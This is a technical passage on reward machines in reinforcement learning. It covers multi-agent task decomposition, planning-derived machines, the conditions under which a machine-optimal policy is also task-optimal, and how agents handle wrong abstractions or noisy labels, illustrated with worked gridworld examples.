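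Varricchione and colleagues then search for a strategy with MCMAS, a model checker, which is a program that tests whether a formula is true in a model. MCMAS goes through the uniform strategies until it finds one that works. In the button task, five decisions are real choices between acting and doing nothing, so there are 2⁵ = 32 uniform strategies. Only the one in which everybody acts reaches the goal. MCMAS returns this strategy as a *witness*, a graph of the states the team passes through, with the joint action that leads from each state to the next.

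### Reading the machines off the witness

The construction for agent i works as follows:

- The states are the classes of witness states that agent i can't tell apart, plus the error state for broken conditions.
- The initial state is the class that contains the starting state.
- The inputs are the postconditions of the joint actions, restricted to the facts that agent i observes.
- A transition joins two classes if the witness has an action leading from a state in one to a state in the other.
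- The reward is 1 for the action that completes an "until" or "next" task, and 0 for other steps. In an "always" task, breaking the condition costs −1.

In an "until" task, an agent that breaks condition A loses only its chance of earning 1, so the expected total reward still equals the probability of success.

The joint machine uses the same construction, with all the agents' observations combined. In the buttons task, it has the five abstract states in a row, with inputs {Y⁺}, {G⁺}, {R⁺} and {Goal⁺}, plus an error state that the team can never enter. It is smaller than the handwritten machine because it has no separate states for one agent waiting on the red button.

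Agent 1's machine merges {Y} and {Y, G} and keeps this:

| State | Input | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {Y⁺} | {Y} or {Y, G} | 0 |
| {Y} or {Y, G} | {R⁺} | {Y, G, R} | 0 |
| {Y, G, R} | {Goal⁺} | {Y, G, R, Goal} | 1 |

Apart from the error state, this is the machine that Neary and colleagues obtained by projection.

The published reward rule gives an agent 1 for the part of the final action's postcondition that it can observe. Agents 2 and 3 do not observe the goal, so for them that part is the empty label. Taken literally, the rule would reward them at almost every step, even when they only move around. The sensible reading follows Neary and colleagues and rewards an agent when it enters the class that contains the final state. For agents 2 and 3, that happens when the red button goes down.

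Varricchione and colleagues prove that the individual machines, run together, give the same reward as the joint machine at every step, with no need for a bisimilarity check. The theorem covers only the event sequences that arise when the team follows the witness strategy. They then derive the same probability bounds as Neary and colleagues and state them for any joint policy, which the theorem does not justify.

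A two-agent version of gathering materials shows how individual and joint machines can give different rewards. Agent 1 fetches wood and observes only wood, agent 2 fetches iron and observes only iron, and the team needs both. Neither agent can tell whether the other has finished, so the only successful uniform strategy has both fetch their material in the same abstract step. The joint machine therefore gives a reward only on the label {has-wood⁺, has-iron⁺}. If the wood arrives at step 5 and the iron at step 9, each individual machine gives a reward of 1, but the joint machine gives none. The bounds would put the team's success probability at 1, while its expected reward from the joint machine is 0. The individual machines' rewards are correct here, since the team has both materials.

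Writing the danger into the "until" condition can rule out the generator problem, where every agent is rewarded but the team fails. Varricchione and colleagues assume that all agents can observe when that condition breaks, so every machine would enter its error state. This gives the agents information that was missing from the projections in the generator example.

### Four benchmarks

Varricchione and colleagues tested the computed machines in four environments. The first two reuse the training method and code of Neary and colleagues.

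| Benchmark | Agents | Training | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Buttons | 3 | 10 rounds of 250,000 steps | handwritten machines | about equal |
| Rendezvous | 10 | 10 rounds of 150,000 steps | handwritten machines | about equal |
| Office World | 1 | 60 rounds of 100,000 steps | handwritten machine | faster with Q-learning, slower with CRM |
| Water World | 2 | 10 million steps per agent | central learner without a machine | central learner never succeeded |

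In Rendezvous, all agents meet at one place and then go to their own goals. Varricchione and colleagues also ran it with 25 agents, which learned to finish in about as many steps as the team of ten, but MCMAS needed 23 hours to find the witness strategy. Training each agent alone keeps learning manageable as the team grows, but the search for a strategy still has to consider all agents at once. According to Alechina and Logan, there can be up to |Act|^(|St|·k) strategies to check, for |Act| actions, |St| abstract states and k agents.

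The Office World task was to bring coffee and mail to the office without breaking decorations. The computed machine requires mail first and then coffee, whereas the handwritten one accepts either order. The fixed order made plain Q-learning converge faster, but CRM was faster with the handwritten machine. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that CRM was faster because the handwritten machine yields four experiences per step instead of three. They also note that a witness containing every strategy would produce exactly the handwritten machine. If a team used such a witness, its agents would also have to agree on which strategy to follow.

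In Water World, two pursuers steer through a continuous space and catch three moving targets by touching them. In the simpler task, agent 1 catches one target, then agent 2 catches another, and finally both touch the third at the same time. The agents with computed machines learned this task and a harder one. Their results varied, with quartiles about 500 steps from the median in the simpler task and about 1,000 in the harder one.

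The central learner's failure is weaker evidence than it looks. The learner received the joint machine's rewards but had no machine to track progress, so it differed from the other agents in memory as well as in training. A central learner that could observe the joint machine's state would be a better comparison.

### Partial-order plans with joint actions

A team can also get its machines from a planner. The method of Trapasso and Jonsson is meant for tasks in which agents must act at the same time, such as pushing a heavy box. Each planning action has a minimum and maximum number of agents, and pushing the box needs at least two.

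Their program translates the team problem into a planning problem for a single agent, which an existing planner solves with a partial-order plan. The program then orders the plan's actions into one sequence and, for each agent, turns the actions that involve it into a chain of machine states. The transitions fire when the preconditions of the next action hold, whereas those in the machines of Varricchione and colleagues fire on postconditions.

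In the paper's example, two agents, a box and a pen are in room a. The box has to go to room b and the pen to room c. Agent 1's machine has three transitions:

1. Both agents and the box are in room a. The agents push the box to room b.
2. Agent 1 and the pen are in room a. Agent 1 picks up the pen.
3. Agent 1 is in room c with the pen. Agent 1 drops it, and the machine pays 1.

Agent 2 takes part only in the push, so its machine needs only the first transition. The agents synchronise at this shared transition. An agent that arrives early stands still until the others are in place, and the program then carries out the joint action automatically. Agents must broadcast the high-level effects of their actions so that the others know when a condition holds.

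Trapasso and Jonsson counted the training steps needed for a near-optimal policy. The central learner used one handwritten machine for the whole team.

| World | Agents | Machines from plans | Central learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office World, task 1 | 2 | 600 | 21,000 |
| Office World, task 2 | 2 | 900 | 65,000 |
| Office World, task 3 | 5 | 215,000 | too large to run |
| Maze, three tasks | 8 | 63,000 to 1,167,000 | too large to run |
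| Temple Quest, three tasks | 10 | 461,000 to 575,000 | too large to run |

Independent Q-learners reached the limit of 1.7 million steps in every task without converging. Trapasso and Jonsson regard them as representative of all methods that distribute learning among agents, but didn't test the stronger ones. Some of the speed-up probably also comes from the automatic joint actions, since the agents don't have to learn to act together at the right moment.

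Sorting the plan into one sequence removes the freedom to order its steps differently, which helped single agents in experiments by Illanes and colleagues. For future work, Trapasso and Jonsson propose building machines directly from the partial-order plan or from several different plans.

### Learning who should do what

In the button task, the walls largely determine which agent does what. Other tasks can be split in many valid ways, and the best split may depend on an unseen map. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) describes three repair robots, two of which must meet at headquarters before the team visits a red and a yellow station. Any robot could visit either station, and it makes sense to send the nearest one, but the joint machine doesn't include the distances needed to identify it.

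The LOTaD method starts from a given joint machine and generates ten valid splits, preferring those that give agents few events and similar amounts of work. At the start of each training episode, it picks one split, favouring those whose parts the agents have recently completed but occasionally trying the others. All agents share one neural network, which receives the chosen split as an input, so a robot that learns the way to headquarters under one split can use it under another.

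LOTaD also drops the assumption that agents don't get in each other's way. In the repair task, only one robot at a time can enter a hazardous area around the stations. A robot that has finished its part there has no reason to leave, even if it is blocking a teammate. Shah and colleagues therefore let every agent observe the joint machine's state, and they add a small reward for completing the whole task. When the agents couldn't observe that state, the team largely failed at the repair task.

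In five environments, including Cooperative Buttons and two kitchens from the game Overcooked, LOTaD did better than a split fixed in advance and better than giving every agent the whole task. The published curves somewhat overstate its advantage, because at each point they show its best result among all ten splits, while the fixed method had only one. LOTaD also needs a suitable number of candidate splits, since a good one may be missing if there are very few, and the agents spend too long trying bad ones if there are very many.

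All these methods assume that the agents share a goal. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) removes that assumption. Each agent has its own machine, doesn't know the others' machines, and learns to predict what the other agents will do.

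## When is the best policy for the machine also the best for the task?

Suppose an agent stands in cell 6 of a corridor and has to make a bridge. Cell 1 contains a toolshed, cell 3 grass, cell 5 wood, cell 9 iron and cell 11 a factory, and the agent picks up whatever it walks over. The best route depends on the reward machine:

| Machine built from | Best route (cells) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| the chain iron, wood, factory | 6, 9, 5, 11 | 13 |
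| the partial-order plan for an iron bridge | 6, 5, 9, 11 | 7 |
| all plans | 6, 5, 3, 1 | 5 |

All three agents build a bridge, and each follows the best policy for its own machine, but only the last agent takes the shortest route. "The agent learns an optimal policy" can therefore mean three different things:

- Learning converges to a machine-optimal policy, which earns the most reward the machine can pay.
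- A machine-optimal policy reaches the goal.
- A machine-optimal policy is task-optimal, so it reaches the goal at the lowest cost in the environment.

Varricchione and colleagues note that reward machines in general guarantee convergence to a machine-optimal policy, but not that this policy is optimal for the task.

Convergence to the best policy for the machine requires the least, because the product process is an ordinary MDP. The agent will learn that policy even if the plan behind the machine is poor or wrong. An agent that chooses among options has a weaker guarantee. At best, it converges to the best policy that its options and restrictions allow, which Illanes and colleagues, following Thomas Dietterich, call *hierarchically optimal*.

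### Rewards that make the agent finish

In their 2020 paper, Illanes and colleagues worked out which rewards and discount factors lead an optimal policy to the goal. They call a policy *proper* if it eventually reaches a goal state with probability 1 from every state of the environment. Their three theorems cover these cases:

| Reward | γ | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| negative at every step, no bonus for the goal | 1 | proper, with the lowest expected cost |
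| 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | below 1 | proper, with the fewest expected steps |
| 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | 1 | has the highest probability of reaching the goal |

The first two theorems assume that a proper policy exists. This is a strong assumption because it covers every state. If the map has a single pit that the agent can't climb out of, no policy is proper, even if the agent can easily avoid the pit.

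The theorems concern tasks whose goal specifies which facts must be true and which must be false at the end. They also apply to reward machines because the product process is also an MDP, with the machine's success state as the goal.

The proof for negative rewards compares expected returns. If a policy isn't proper, then from some state it may never reach the goal. It would then incur a cost at every step forever, so its expected return from that state is −∞. A proper policy has a finite expected return from every state, so the optimal policy must be proper. Among proper policies, the one with the highest expected return has the lowest expected cost.

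A similar argument shows that the optimal policy is proper when reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is below 1. If a policy got stuck, its return from there would be 0, while a proper policy would have a positive expected return. However, the theorem's claim about the fewest expected steps is true only if the number of steps isn't random. Suppose a robot can use the stairs, which always take six steps, or a lift, which takes two steps half the time and 12 otherwise, for an average of seven. With γ = 0.9, the stairs have a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.590, and the lift has an expected return of (0.9 + 0.9¹¹)/2, about 0.607. The optimal policy uses the lift, although the stairs are faster on average, because finishing five steps early raises the discounted return by more than finishing five steps late lowers it.

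With γ = 1 and a reward only at the goal, the return is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected return is the probability of success. It doesn't depend on how quickly the agent succeeds. The usual way to get a policy from Q-learning, as Illanes and colleagues describe, is to pick the action with the largest q-value in each state. In the three-cell corridor with coffee on the right and the office on the left, a robot in the middle that already has coffee has a q-value of 1 for going left. Going right also has a q-value of 1, because the robot can still come back and deliver the coffee. Even with perfectly correct q-values, a robot that breaks ties badly can walk back and forth forever. A discount factor slightly below 1 removes the tie.

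### Rewards that make the agent stall

Other combinations of rewards and discounting can make it optimal never to finish. In an example from Illanes and colleagues, an agent that receives only negative rewards and has a discount factor below 1 may prefer a small penalty forever to one large penalty on the way to the goal.

In the office world, an ordinary move has a penalty of 1 and stepping on a decoration has a penalty of 10. Suppose a decoration blocks the only way to the goal, which is one step beyond it. With γ = 0.9, crossing the decoration to reach the goal gives a total penalty of 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. Pacing between two empty cells forever gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy is to pace. With γ = 1, crossing gives 11 and pacing forever gives an infinite penalty, so the agent crosses. But if the episode ends after ten steps, pacing gives only 10, and the agent paces even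 with γ = 1. Positive rewards along the way can also stop an agent from finishing, because it may keep collecting them instead.

The maximally permissive machine avoids this problem because it gives a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. Reaching the goal ends these penalties, so it is better than continuing to walk, whatever the discount factor γ. An episode limit doesn't change this as long as the agent can reach the goal in time. The 2019 machines of Illanes and colleagues, which give a reward of 1 for completing the plan and 0 before that, also avoid the problem if γ is below 1.

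Infinite penalties can also make it optimal to do nothing. In their lecture, Alechina and Logan describe machines that give a reward of 1 for completing a task and −∞ for breaking a condition, such as stepping on a decoration. They state that if such a machine is built from a temporal logic formula, an optimal policy satisfies the formula whenever that is possible. In a random environment, "possible" has to mean possible with certainty. If the floor is slippery and every route to the office has a 1% risk of ending on a decoration, every attempt has an expected return of −∞. Standing still has a return of 0, so the optimal policy never delivers the coffee, although the agent could deliver it 99% of the time.

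### What the planning domain has to get right

A suitable reward helps only if some policy can reach the goal. A plan gives reason to believe such a policy exists, if the planning actions match what the agent can do in the environment. The 2020 and 2026 papers each define what counts as a match.

Illanes and colleagues call their condition *consistency*. As before, each planning action a has an option that stops when a certain condition on the facts holds. The planning domain is consistent with the environment if every optimal policy for such an option stops with probability 1 and has exactly the effects in the domain. If the agent starts the option in a state s where a is applicable and stops in s′, then

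L(s′) = (L(s) \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺.

If the domain is consistent, the rewards are suitable and a plan works from the current state, the hierarchically optimal policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The proof considers a policy that carries out the plan's options in order. Each option ends in the planning state that the domain predicts, so the next action is applicable, and the last option ends in a goal state. The agent's restrictions allow this policy, and the rewards make it better than any policy that might fail, so the best allowed policy must also reach the goal with probability 1.

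The equation permits no side effects, and the paper's own example violates it. The published action get-coffee makes have-coffee true and makes nothing false. If the robot starts in the office, at-office should therefore stay true, but the robot has to leave the office to fetch the coffee. Adding at-office to the facts that get-coffee deletes would fix this case. The action deliver-coffee is harder to fix, because a robot that arrives with both coffee and mail delivers both. Illanes and colleagues assume consistency only in their proofs and warn that it is difficult to establish, since it depends on how optimal policies behave in a complex environment.

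For teams, Varricchione and colleagues use a weaker condition. An abstract model is a *safe abstraction* if a suitable joint policy exists for each of its transitions. For a transition from abstract state q to abstract state q′, the policy must eventually take the agents from any environment state with the same facts as q to one with the same facts as q′. A task is *learnable* if the abstract model is safe and contains a uniform strategy for the task from some abstract state. The agents can then complete the task in the environment by chaining the policies for the strategy's transitions.

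A safe abstraction requires only that a suitable policy exists, whereas consistency restricts each option's optimal policies. If the fastest way to fetch iron also picks up grass, the domain is inconsistent, but it can still be safe if a slower way avoids the grass. Varricchione and colleagues explicitly leave rewards out of their definition, and without discounting, a slow strategy earns as much reward as a fast one under their machines for reaching a goal.

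Neither consistency nor safety guarantees task-optimality. If someone deleted grass and the toolshed from the bridge domain, the remaining actions could still be consistent and safe. But a machine built from the reduced domain would send the agent in the corridor to the factory, two steps further than necessary.

### More plans, better policies

The order of the three machines in the corridor, from 13 steps to 7 to 5, illustrates two dominance theorems. For agents with options, Illanes and colleagues proved in 2020 that

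π* ≥ π*ₕ ≥ π*ₚ ≥ π*ₛ,

where π* is the best policy of all, π*ₕ the best one with a free choice of options, π*ₚ the best one that follows a partial-order plan and π*ₛ the best one that follows a sequential plan. One policy is at least as good as another here if its expected return is at least as high. The 2024 theorem of Varricchione and colleagues compares machines instead. The optimal policy for the machine with all plans is at least as good as the one for a machine with a single partial-order plan, which in turn is at least as good as the one for a machine with a single sequential plan.

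Both proofs compare sets of policies, using the fact that the best policy in a set can't be worse than the best policy in any of its subsets. A sequential plan is one linearisation of a partial-order plan, so an agent that may follow the partial-order plan can choose that linearisation. Similarly, an agent that may follow any plan can choose the partial-order plan.

This argument works only if the sequential plan belongs to the partial-order plan. In the corridor, the sequential plan wood, grass, toolshed takes five steps, while the partial-order plan for an iron bridge takes seven. The sequential plan is shorter because it makes the other kind of bridge. The proof by Varricchione and colleagues includes this restriction, but their statement of the theorem does not.

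The comparison also needs a common measure of quality. The single-plan machines from 2019 give a reward of 1 at the end, so with γ = 0.9 the seven-step route has a return of 0.9⁶, about 0.53. The machine with all plans gives −1 for every step except the last, so with γ = 1 the five-step route has a return of −4. Comparing these returns would make the longer route look better. The theorem makes sense if we judge every policy by the same reward, such as the −1 per step that Varricchione and colleagues used to evaluate their agents. This problem doesn't arise in the 2020 theorem, because all the methods receive the same reward from the environment.

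Dominance can also fail when the agent departs from its plan. Illanes and colleagues point out that an agent using the 2020 system's optional monitor, which can skip steps of a plan, may do better than one that chooses options freely, or worse than one that strictly follows a sequential plan.

### When the machine accepts the fastest route

Dominance shows that the machine with all plans is the best of the three, but not that its optimal policy is the best possible. For that, Varricchione and colleagues require the planning domain to be *adequate* for the goal, which means two things:

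- The facts in the domain can express the goal.
- A policy that reaches the goal in the fewest steps encounters all the labels of some plan, in an order that the plan allows.

The paper's second theorem states that the optimal policy for the machine with all plans is also optimal for the task if the machine comes from an adequate domain.

The published proof is one sentence stating that any fastest policy must pass through the waypoints in the machine. The full argument has two steps. First, the fastest policy passes through the waypoints of some plan, so the machine registers success at the end. Second, the machine gives a reward of -1 for each step, so no policy can get a higher total reward than the fastest one unless the machine ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal. If the machine never ends the episode early, its optimal policy therefore takes as few steps as the fastest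 policy.

The theorem is about the number of steps, which is equivalent to the total penalty only if every step has the same penalty. In an office where stepping on a decoration has a penalty of 10, a machine with a penalty of 1 for every step would lead the robot over the decorations whenever that route is shorter.

Varricchione and colleagues give an example of an inadequate domain, in which the agent can build a bridge from grass but the domain has no label for grass. They state that the domains in their experiments are adequate for all three tasks. Adequacy is difficult to check directly because that requires knowing the fastest routes, which the agent is supposed to find. It is easier to check whether the domain lists every way of making each goal fact true, along with everything each way requires. If it does, every successful route contains the actions of some plan, possibly with unnecessary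 steps in between.

### A detour around the grass

Those unnecessary steps expose a gap in the proof. The machine may fail to register a plan's waypoints if the agent encounters other labels between them. The following example uses the paper's bridge domain but is not from the paper.

Five cells in a row contain the agent, wood, grass, iron and a factory, in that order. The row above them is empty, and the toolshed is 20 steps away. The fastest way to make a bridge is to walk straight to the factory, which takes four steps, though the agent picks up grass it doesn't need. Walking around the grass takes six steps.

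On the straight route, the machine reads the label for wood and then the label for grass. Wood followed by grass is the beginning of a plan for a rope bridge, so the machine moves to the history that ends in {has-wood, has-grass}. It has no history with all three materials, so it stays there when the agent picks up the iron. At the factory it reads {has-bridge⁺, has-wood⁻, has-iron⁻} and computes the planning state

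({has-wood, has-grass} \ {has-wood, has-iron}) ∪ {has-bridge} = {has-grass, has-bridge}.

This is a goal state, but the agent's history is not a linearisation of any plan. What happens next depends on the rule for ending the task:

- If any label that makes the goal true ends the task, the machine registers success after four steps. The grass costs nothing, and the machine-optimal policy is task-optimal.
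- If only a completed plan ends the task, the machine ignores the bridge. The best policy walks around the grass and takes six steps.

The dominance theorem also fails under the stricter rule. A machine built only from the partial-order plan for an iron bridge is unaffected by the grass and accepts the four-step route, so adding the plan for a rope bridge makes the best policy take two more steps.

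The paper's formula supports the more generous rule, but its explanation of the formula mentions a completed linearisation. In the explanation, the machine stays where it is if the new history is not the beginning of a linearisation "or" the new planning state is not a goal. Taken literally, this "or" would prevent the machine from ever registering success, because a finished plan doesn't count as a beginning. The sentence makes sense only if the machine stays only when both are true, which agrees with the formula. So the published definition loses nothing in this example. The experiments don't show which rule the program used, because the gold-or-gem result would be the same under either rule if no unneeded material lay on the way.

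The same map shows that the three conditions on the planning domain differ. The table also includes a version of the map without its second row, where the agent can't avoid the grass.

| Condition | Agent can walk around the grass | Grass blocks the only path |
|---|---|---|
| consistency | fails | fails |
| safe abstraction | holds | fails |
| adequacy for the goal | holds | holds |

Consistency fails on both maps because the fastest way to fetch iron also changes has-grass. The abstraction is safe only if some policy leads from {has-wood} to {has-wood, has-iron}, which requires a way around the grass. Adequacy holds on both maps because the fastest route reaches wood, iron and factory in the right order. This assumes that "labels" in the definition means the labels of a plan's actions, as the paper's example suggests. If it meant complete planning states, adequacy would fail on both maps,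 because the agent never has wood and iron without grass.

### A goal with two facts

The generous rule fixes the problem in the bridge task because a single label makes the whole goal true, but it does not always help when the goal consists of two facts that become true at different times. Suppose the agent needs both a stick and a bridge, and its plans may use get-wood twice. As before, a workbench turns wood into a stick. On one possible map, the fastest route passes wood, grass, iron, the factory, wood again and the workbench. The table omits the "has-" prefix from each fact.

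| Agent reaches | True in the environment | Machine's planning state |
|---|---|---|
| wood | wood | wood |
| grass | wood, grass | wood, grass |
| iron | wood, grass, iron | wood, grass |
| factory | grass, bridge | wood, grass |
| wood | wood, grass, bridge | wood, grass |
| workbench | grass, bridge, stick | grass, stick |

At the factory, the machine computes {has-grass, has-bridge}. It stays in its old state and doesn't record the bridge, because the new state is neither a goal state (the stick is missing) nor part of any plan (no plan collects grass for an iron bridge). When the agent makes the stick, it has completed the task, but the machine can't advance until has-bridge becomes true. That never happens, because has-bridge is already true and can't become true again.

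The domain is adequate because the fastest route encounters every label of the plan that builds an iron bridge and then makes a stick. But the machine-optimal policy has to avoid this route, so the theorem about adequate domains fails under the published definition. The dominance theorem also fails, because a machine built from that plan alone would ignore the grass and register success.

The machine that keeps all reachable planning states avoids this problem. If it starts in the right state, it registers success as soon as the agent reaches the goal, whatever the agent picked up on the way, so the fastest route no longer has to match a plan. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 1, the theorem of Illanes and colleagues on negative rewards implies that an optimal policy for this machine is also optimal for the task, measured in steps, provided a proper policy exists.

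### Limiting the loss from options

An agent that learns individual moves can follow any route the machine accepts. An agent that executes options in sequence may lose more because, as in the earlier example with two wood cells, the quickest way to one subgoal can lengthen the whole task. The inequality π* ≥ π*ₕ allows for this loss but does not limit it.

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, do provide a limit. They divide the environment states into blocks, with one block for each abstract state. In the bridge task, a block could contain all the environment states with the same facts. The abstract model is a small decision process with its own discount factor γ̄. For each abstract action in a block, it yields two kinds of numbers:

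- Ṽ, the discounted reward the agent collects before it leaves the block;
- h̃, one number for each neighbouring block, which combines the probability of moving there with the time it takes. Apart from a constant factor of 1 − γ, a certain arrival after k steps counts as γᵏ.

Both may depend on the block the agent came from, because that affects where it enters.

Let V and h be the corresponding numbers for an option in the real environment. The abstraction is *(α, β)-realizable* if every abstract action has an option such that, from every state where the agent can enter the block,

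(1 − γ)(Ṽ − V) ≤ α and h̃ − h ≤ β for every neighbouring block.

This means that the abstract model can't be much too optimistic. The abstraction is *admissible* if it is never too pessimistic, so for every option there is an abstract action with numbers at least as high. Cipollone and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, one can take the optimal policy of the abstract model, replace each abstract action by its option, and lose at most

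ε = (α(1 − γ̄) + βn) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

compared with the best policy in the environment, where n is the number of abstract states. Admissibility ensures that the best abstract value is at least as high as the value of any real policy. Realizability ensures that the options come within ε of the abstract value. If α and β are both 0, the options together form an optimal policy.

One pair of numbers has to fit every entry point, which is difficult. In an example from the paper, where γ = 0.95, one entry to a block is 11 steps from the exit and another is 21. Without the constant factor, their h values are 0.57 and 0.34. At a tolerance of 0.09, an abstract model with a value of 0.6 is close enough for the first entry but not for the second.

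The bridge task has the same problem if the map has two wood cells, one 3 steps from the iron and the other 13. The agent can enter the {has-wood} block at either cell. With γ = 0.95, the values at these cells are about 0.86 and 0.51. If the model uses 0.86, it is 0.34 too high for the distant cell, and if it uses 0.51, it isn't admissible. Knowing the previous block doesn't help, because the agent arrives from the block with no materials in both cases.

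The limit is also loose unless the errors are tiny. With γ = γ̄ = 0.95, nine abstract states and α = 0, the formula gives ε = 72,000β. Cipollone and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so no policy can have a return above 20. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require a β of about 0.000014 or less.

Their learning algorithm, RARL, starts with an abstraction and learns an option for each abstract action it needs. Each option must reach the neighbouring blocks as reliably and quickly as the model requires and, within that constraint, collect as much reward as possible on the way. When the model's rewards turn out to be too high, RARL lowers them and computes a new abstract policy. Cipollone and colleagues prove that with high probability it finds a near-optimal policy within a polynomial number of samples. RARL can't change how the environment is divided into blocks, so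 it couldn't separate the two wood cells by itself.

A planning domain alone doesn't contain enough information to apply this theory. The domain specifies that get-iron makes has-iron true, but not how long get-iron takes from each place where the agent might have picked up wood.

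## What happens when the abstraction or the labels are wrong?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that planning actions have the effects listed in the domain and that labels are correct. Both assumptions can fail in real environments. If the domain lists the wrong effects for an action, the agent can find out by checking which facts hold afterwards. That check depends on the labels, so if they are wrong, it is unreliable and the agent has to estimate how far the task has progressed.

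### An effect missing from the domain

In the Minecraft-style world that Illanes and colleagues used in 2020, carrying wood across a tool bench automatically turns the wood into a plank, even if the agent still needs it as wood. An agent may well cross the bench on its way to fetch iron, but the planning domain does not include losing wood as an effect of fetching iron.

Suppose the agent follows the plan get-wood, get-iron, use-factory, and the bench lies between the wood and the iron. The bench turns the wood into a plank on the way, so the agent reaches the iron with no wood. The program has marked both gathering actions as done, so it sends the agent to the factory. Nothing happens there, and the plan has no steps left.

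A maximally permissive reward machine makes a similar mistake. When the wood disappears, the machine reads {has-wood⁻}. No planning action has that label, so the machine stays in the state for an agent with wood. When the agent then gets iron, the machine moves to the state for an agent with both materials. It would still register success if the agent fetched more wood and built the bridge, but until then its state wrongly indicates that the agent should go to the factory. The machine that keeps all reachable planning states applies every change it reads, so it correctly ends up in {has-iron}.

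Mismatches like this one may explain why the partial-order method had no advantage over standard hierarchical learning in this world. Strictly following a sequential plan gave reasonable results after very little training, possibly because it leaves the meta-controller nothing to learn, whereas a partial-order plan requires it to learn from episodes spoiled by such accidents.

### Checking the plan against the facts

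The optional monitor in the 2020 system of Illanes and colleagues checks, between options, whether the rest of the plan can still work. It relies on *plan regression*, which computes what must be true before an action so that a given condition holds after it. Let C⁺ be the facts that the condition requires to be true and C⁻ those it requires to be false. The regression of C through action a is

R(C, a) = ⟨(C⁺ \ eff⁺) ∪ pre⁺, (C⁻ \ eff⁻) ∪ pre⁻⟩.

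In words, remove what the action achieves and add what it needs. The formula is valid only if the action doesn't spoil the condition, so it must not delete a fact in C⁺ or add one in C⁻. (The paper prints a stricter requirement, that all the action's effects belong to the condition. Taken literally, this would exclude use-factory, because the goal doesn't mention the wood and iron that the factory uses up.)

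Starting from the goal and working backwards through the iron-bridge plan gives one condition for each remaining part of the plan:

| Actions still to do | Must be true now |
|---|---|
| none | has-bridge |
| use-factory | has-wood, has-iron |
| get-iron, use-factory | has-wood |
| get-wood, get-iron, use-factory | nothing |

*Execution monitoring*, a method that Illanes and colleagues take from Fritz and McIlraith (2007), looks for the shortest remaining plan whose condition holds and carries out its first action. With the bench in the way, it works like this:

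1. The agent has nothing. Only the last row holds, so it fetches wood.
2. The agent has wood, so the third row holds and it goes for the iron.
3. It crosses the bench and arrives with a plank and iron. Only the last row holds, so it fetches wood again.
4. It now has wood and iron. The second row holds, so it skips get-iron and goes to the factory.

For partial-order plans, an algorithm by Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011) computes the conditions for all linearisations without listing them one by one.

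In the Minecraft-style world, monitoring significantly improved the partial-order method, though the agents still didn't converge to high-quality policies. In the office world, monitoring made the sequential method's results slightly more stable.

Monitoring detects an accident only after it has happened. If the bench also lies between the wood and the factory, the agent may lose its wood on every trip, and the monitor will keep sending it back for more. The reward for the option that reaches the factory doesn't depend on whether the agent still has wood, so the option isn't trained to avoid the bench. Calling the planner again, as a system by Grounds and Kudenko (2008) did when a plan's preconditions failed, would not prevent these losses either if the domain stayed the same, but it could find a plan that uses the plank.

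According to Illanes and colleagues, an optimal policy is still guaranteed to reach the goal if monitoring only ever replaces a longer remaining plan with a shorter one, as in step 4. The guarantee does not cover sending the agent back for wood, as in step 3.

### When the agent can't see the machine's state

Monitoring works only if the agent can tell whether it has wood. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied agents that can't be sure of such facts. They model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with the same states ⟨s, u⟩, transitions and rewards as the product process. The agent sees only s, and it can't compute u because it doesn't have the true labelling function.

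*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends this to environments that are themselves only partly visible. The agent has an *abstraction model*, which turns its history of observations and actions into evidence about the task, such as "this cell contains gold with probability 0.6". The true labels still determine the reward, which the agent needs only during training.

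The choice of abstraction model provably never changes which behaviour is optimal, because the model only processes a history the agent already has. A good model does make the optimal behaviour easier to learn. If the agent sees the full environment state, hiding the true labels doesn't change the optimal behaviour either, because the labels are a function of what the agent sees. In a partly visible environment, the true labels can contain extra information, so an agent that sees them may do better.

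### A calculation with fool's gold

In the paper's main example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Visiting the depot ends the episode. Four distant cells contain gold, and two nearer ones contain pyrite, which looks similar. The robot assigns each gold cell a 0.8 probability of containing gold, and the two pyrite cells probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3.

The simplest method is *thresholding*. The program treats a fact as true if its probability is at least 0.5 and runs the reward machine as usual. A second method, *independent belief updating*, keeps a probability ũ(u) for every machine state. If P(σ) is the estimated probability of label σ at the current step, the new belief is

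ũₜ(u) = Σ P(σ) ũₜ₋₁(u′),

where the sum covers all pairs of u′ and σ with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.

The table compares the two estimates of the probability that the robot has gold with the correct probability given what the robot knows. The last row is for a hypothetical map with three independent cells, each at 0.3.

| The robot digs | Thresholding | Independent updating | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| three times in the 0.6 cell | 1 | 0.94 | 0.6 |
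| three times in the 0.3 cell | 0 | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| once in each of three 0.3 cells | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Thresholding removes the uncertainty before the label reaches the reward machine, so it treats a 60% chance as certain and ignores three 30% chances. Digging in the same cell again doesn't reveal the mistake, because the cell produces the same wrong label every time.

Independent updating retains uncertainty but treats every dig as new evidence. After k digs in a cell with a 0.3 probability of yielding gold, its estimate of the probability that the agent has found gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which approaches 1. The probability should stay at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does.

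A correct belief lets the policy decide whether another dig is worth the effort. If the cells are independent, digging in one of the 0.8 cells gives the robot a 0.8 chance of having gold, and digging in two raises that to 0.96. On a small grid, the program can keep the belief correct by updating it only the first time the robot digs in each cell. With camera images, the robot may never see exactly the same state twice, so this rule no longer works.

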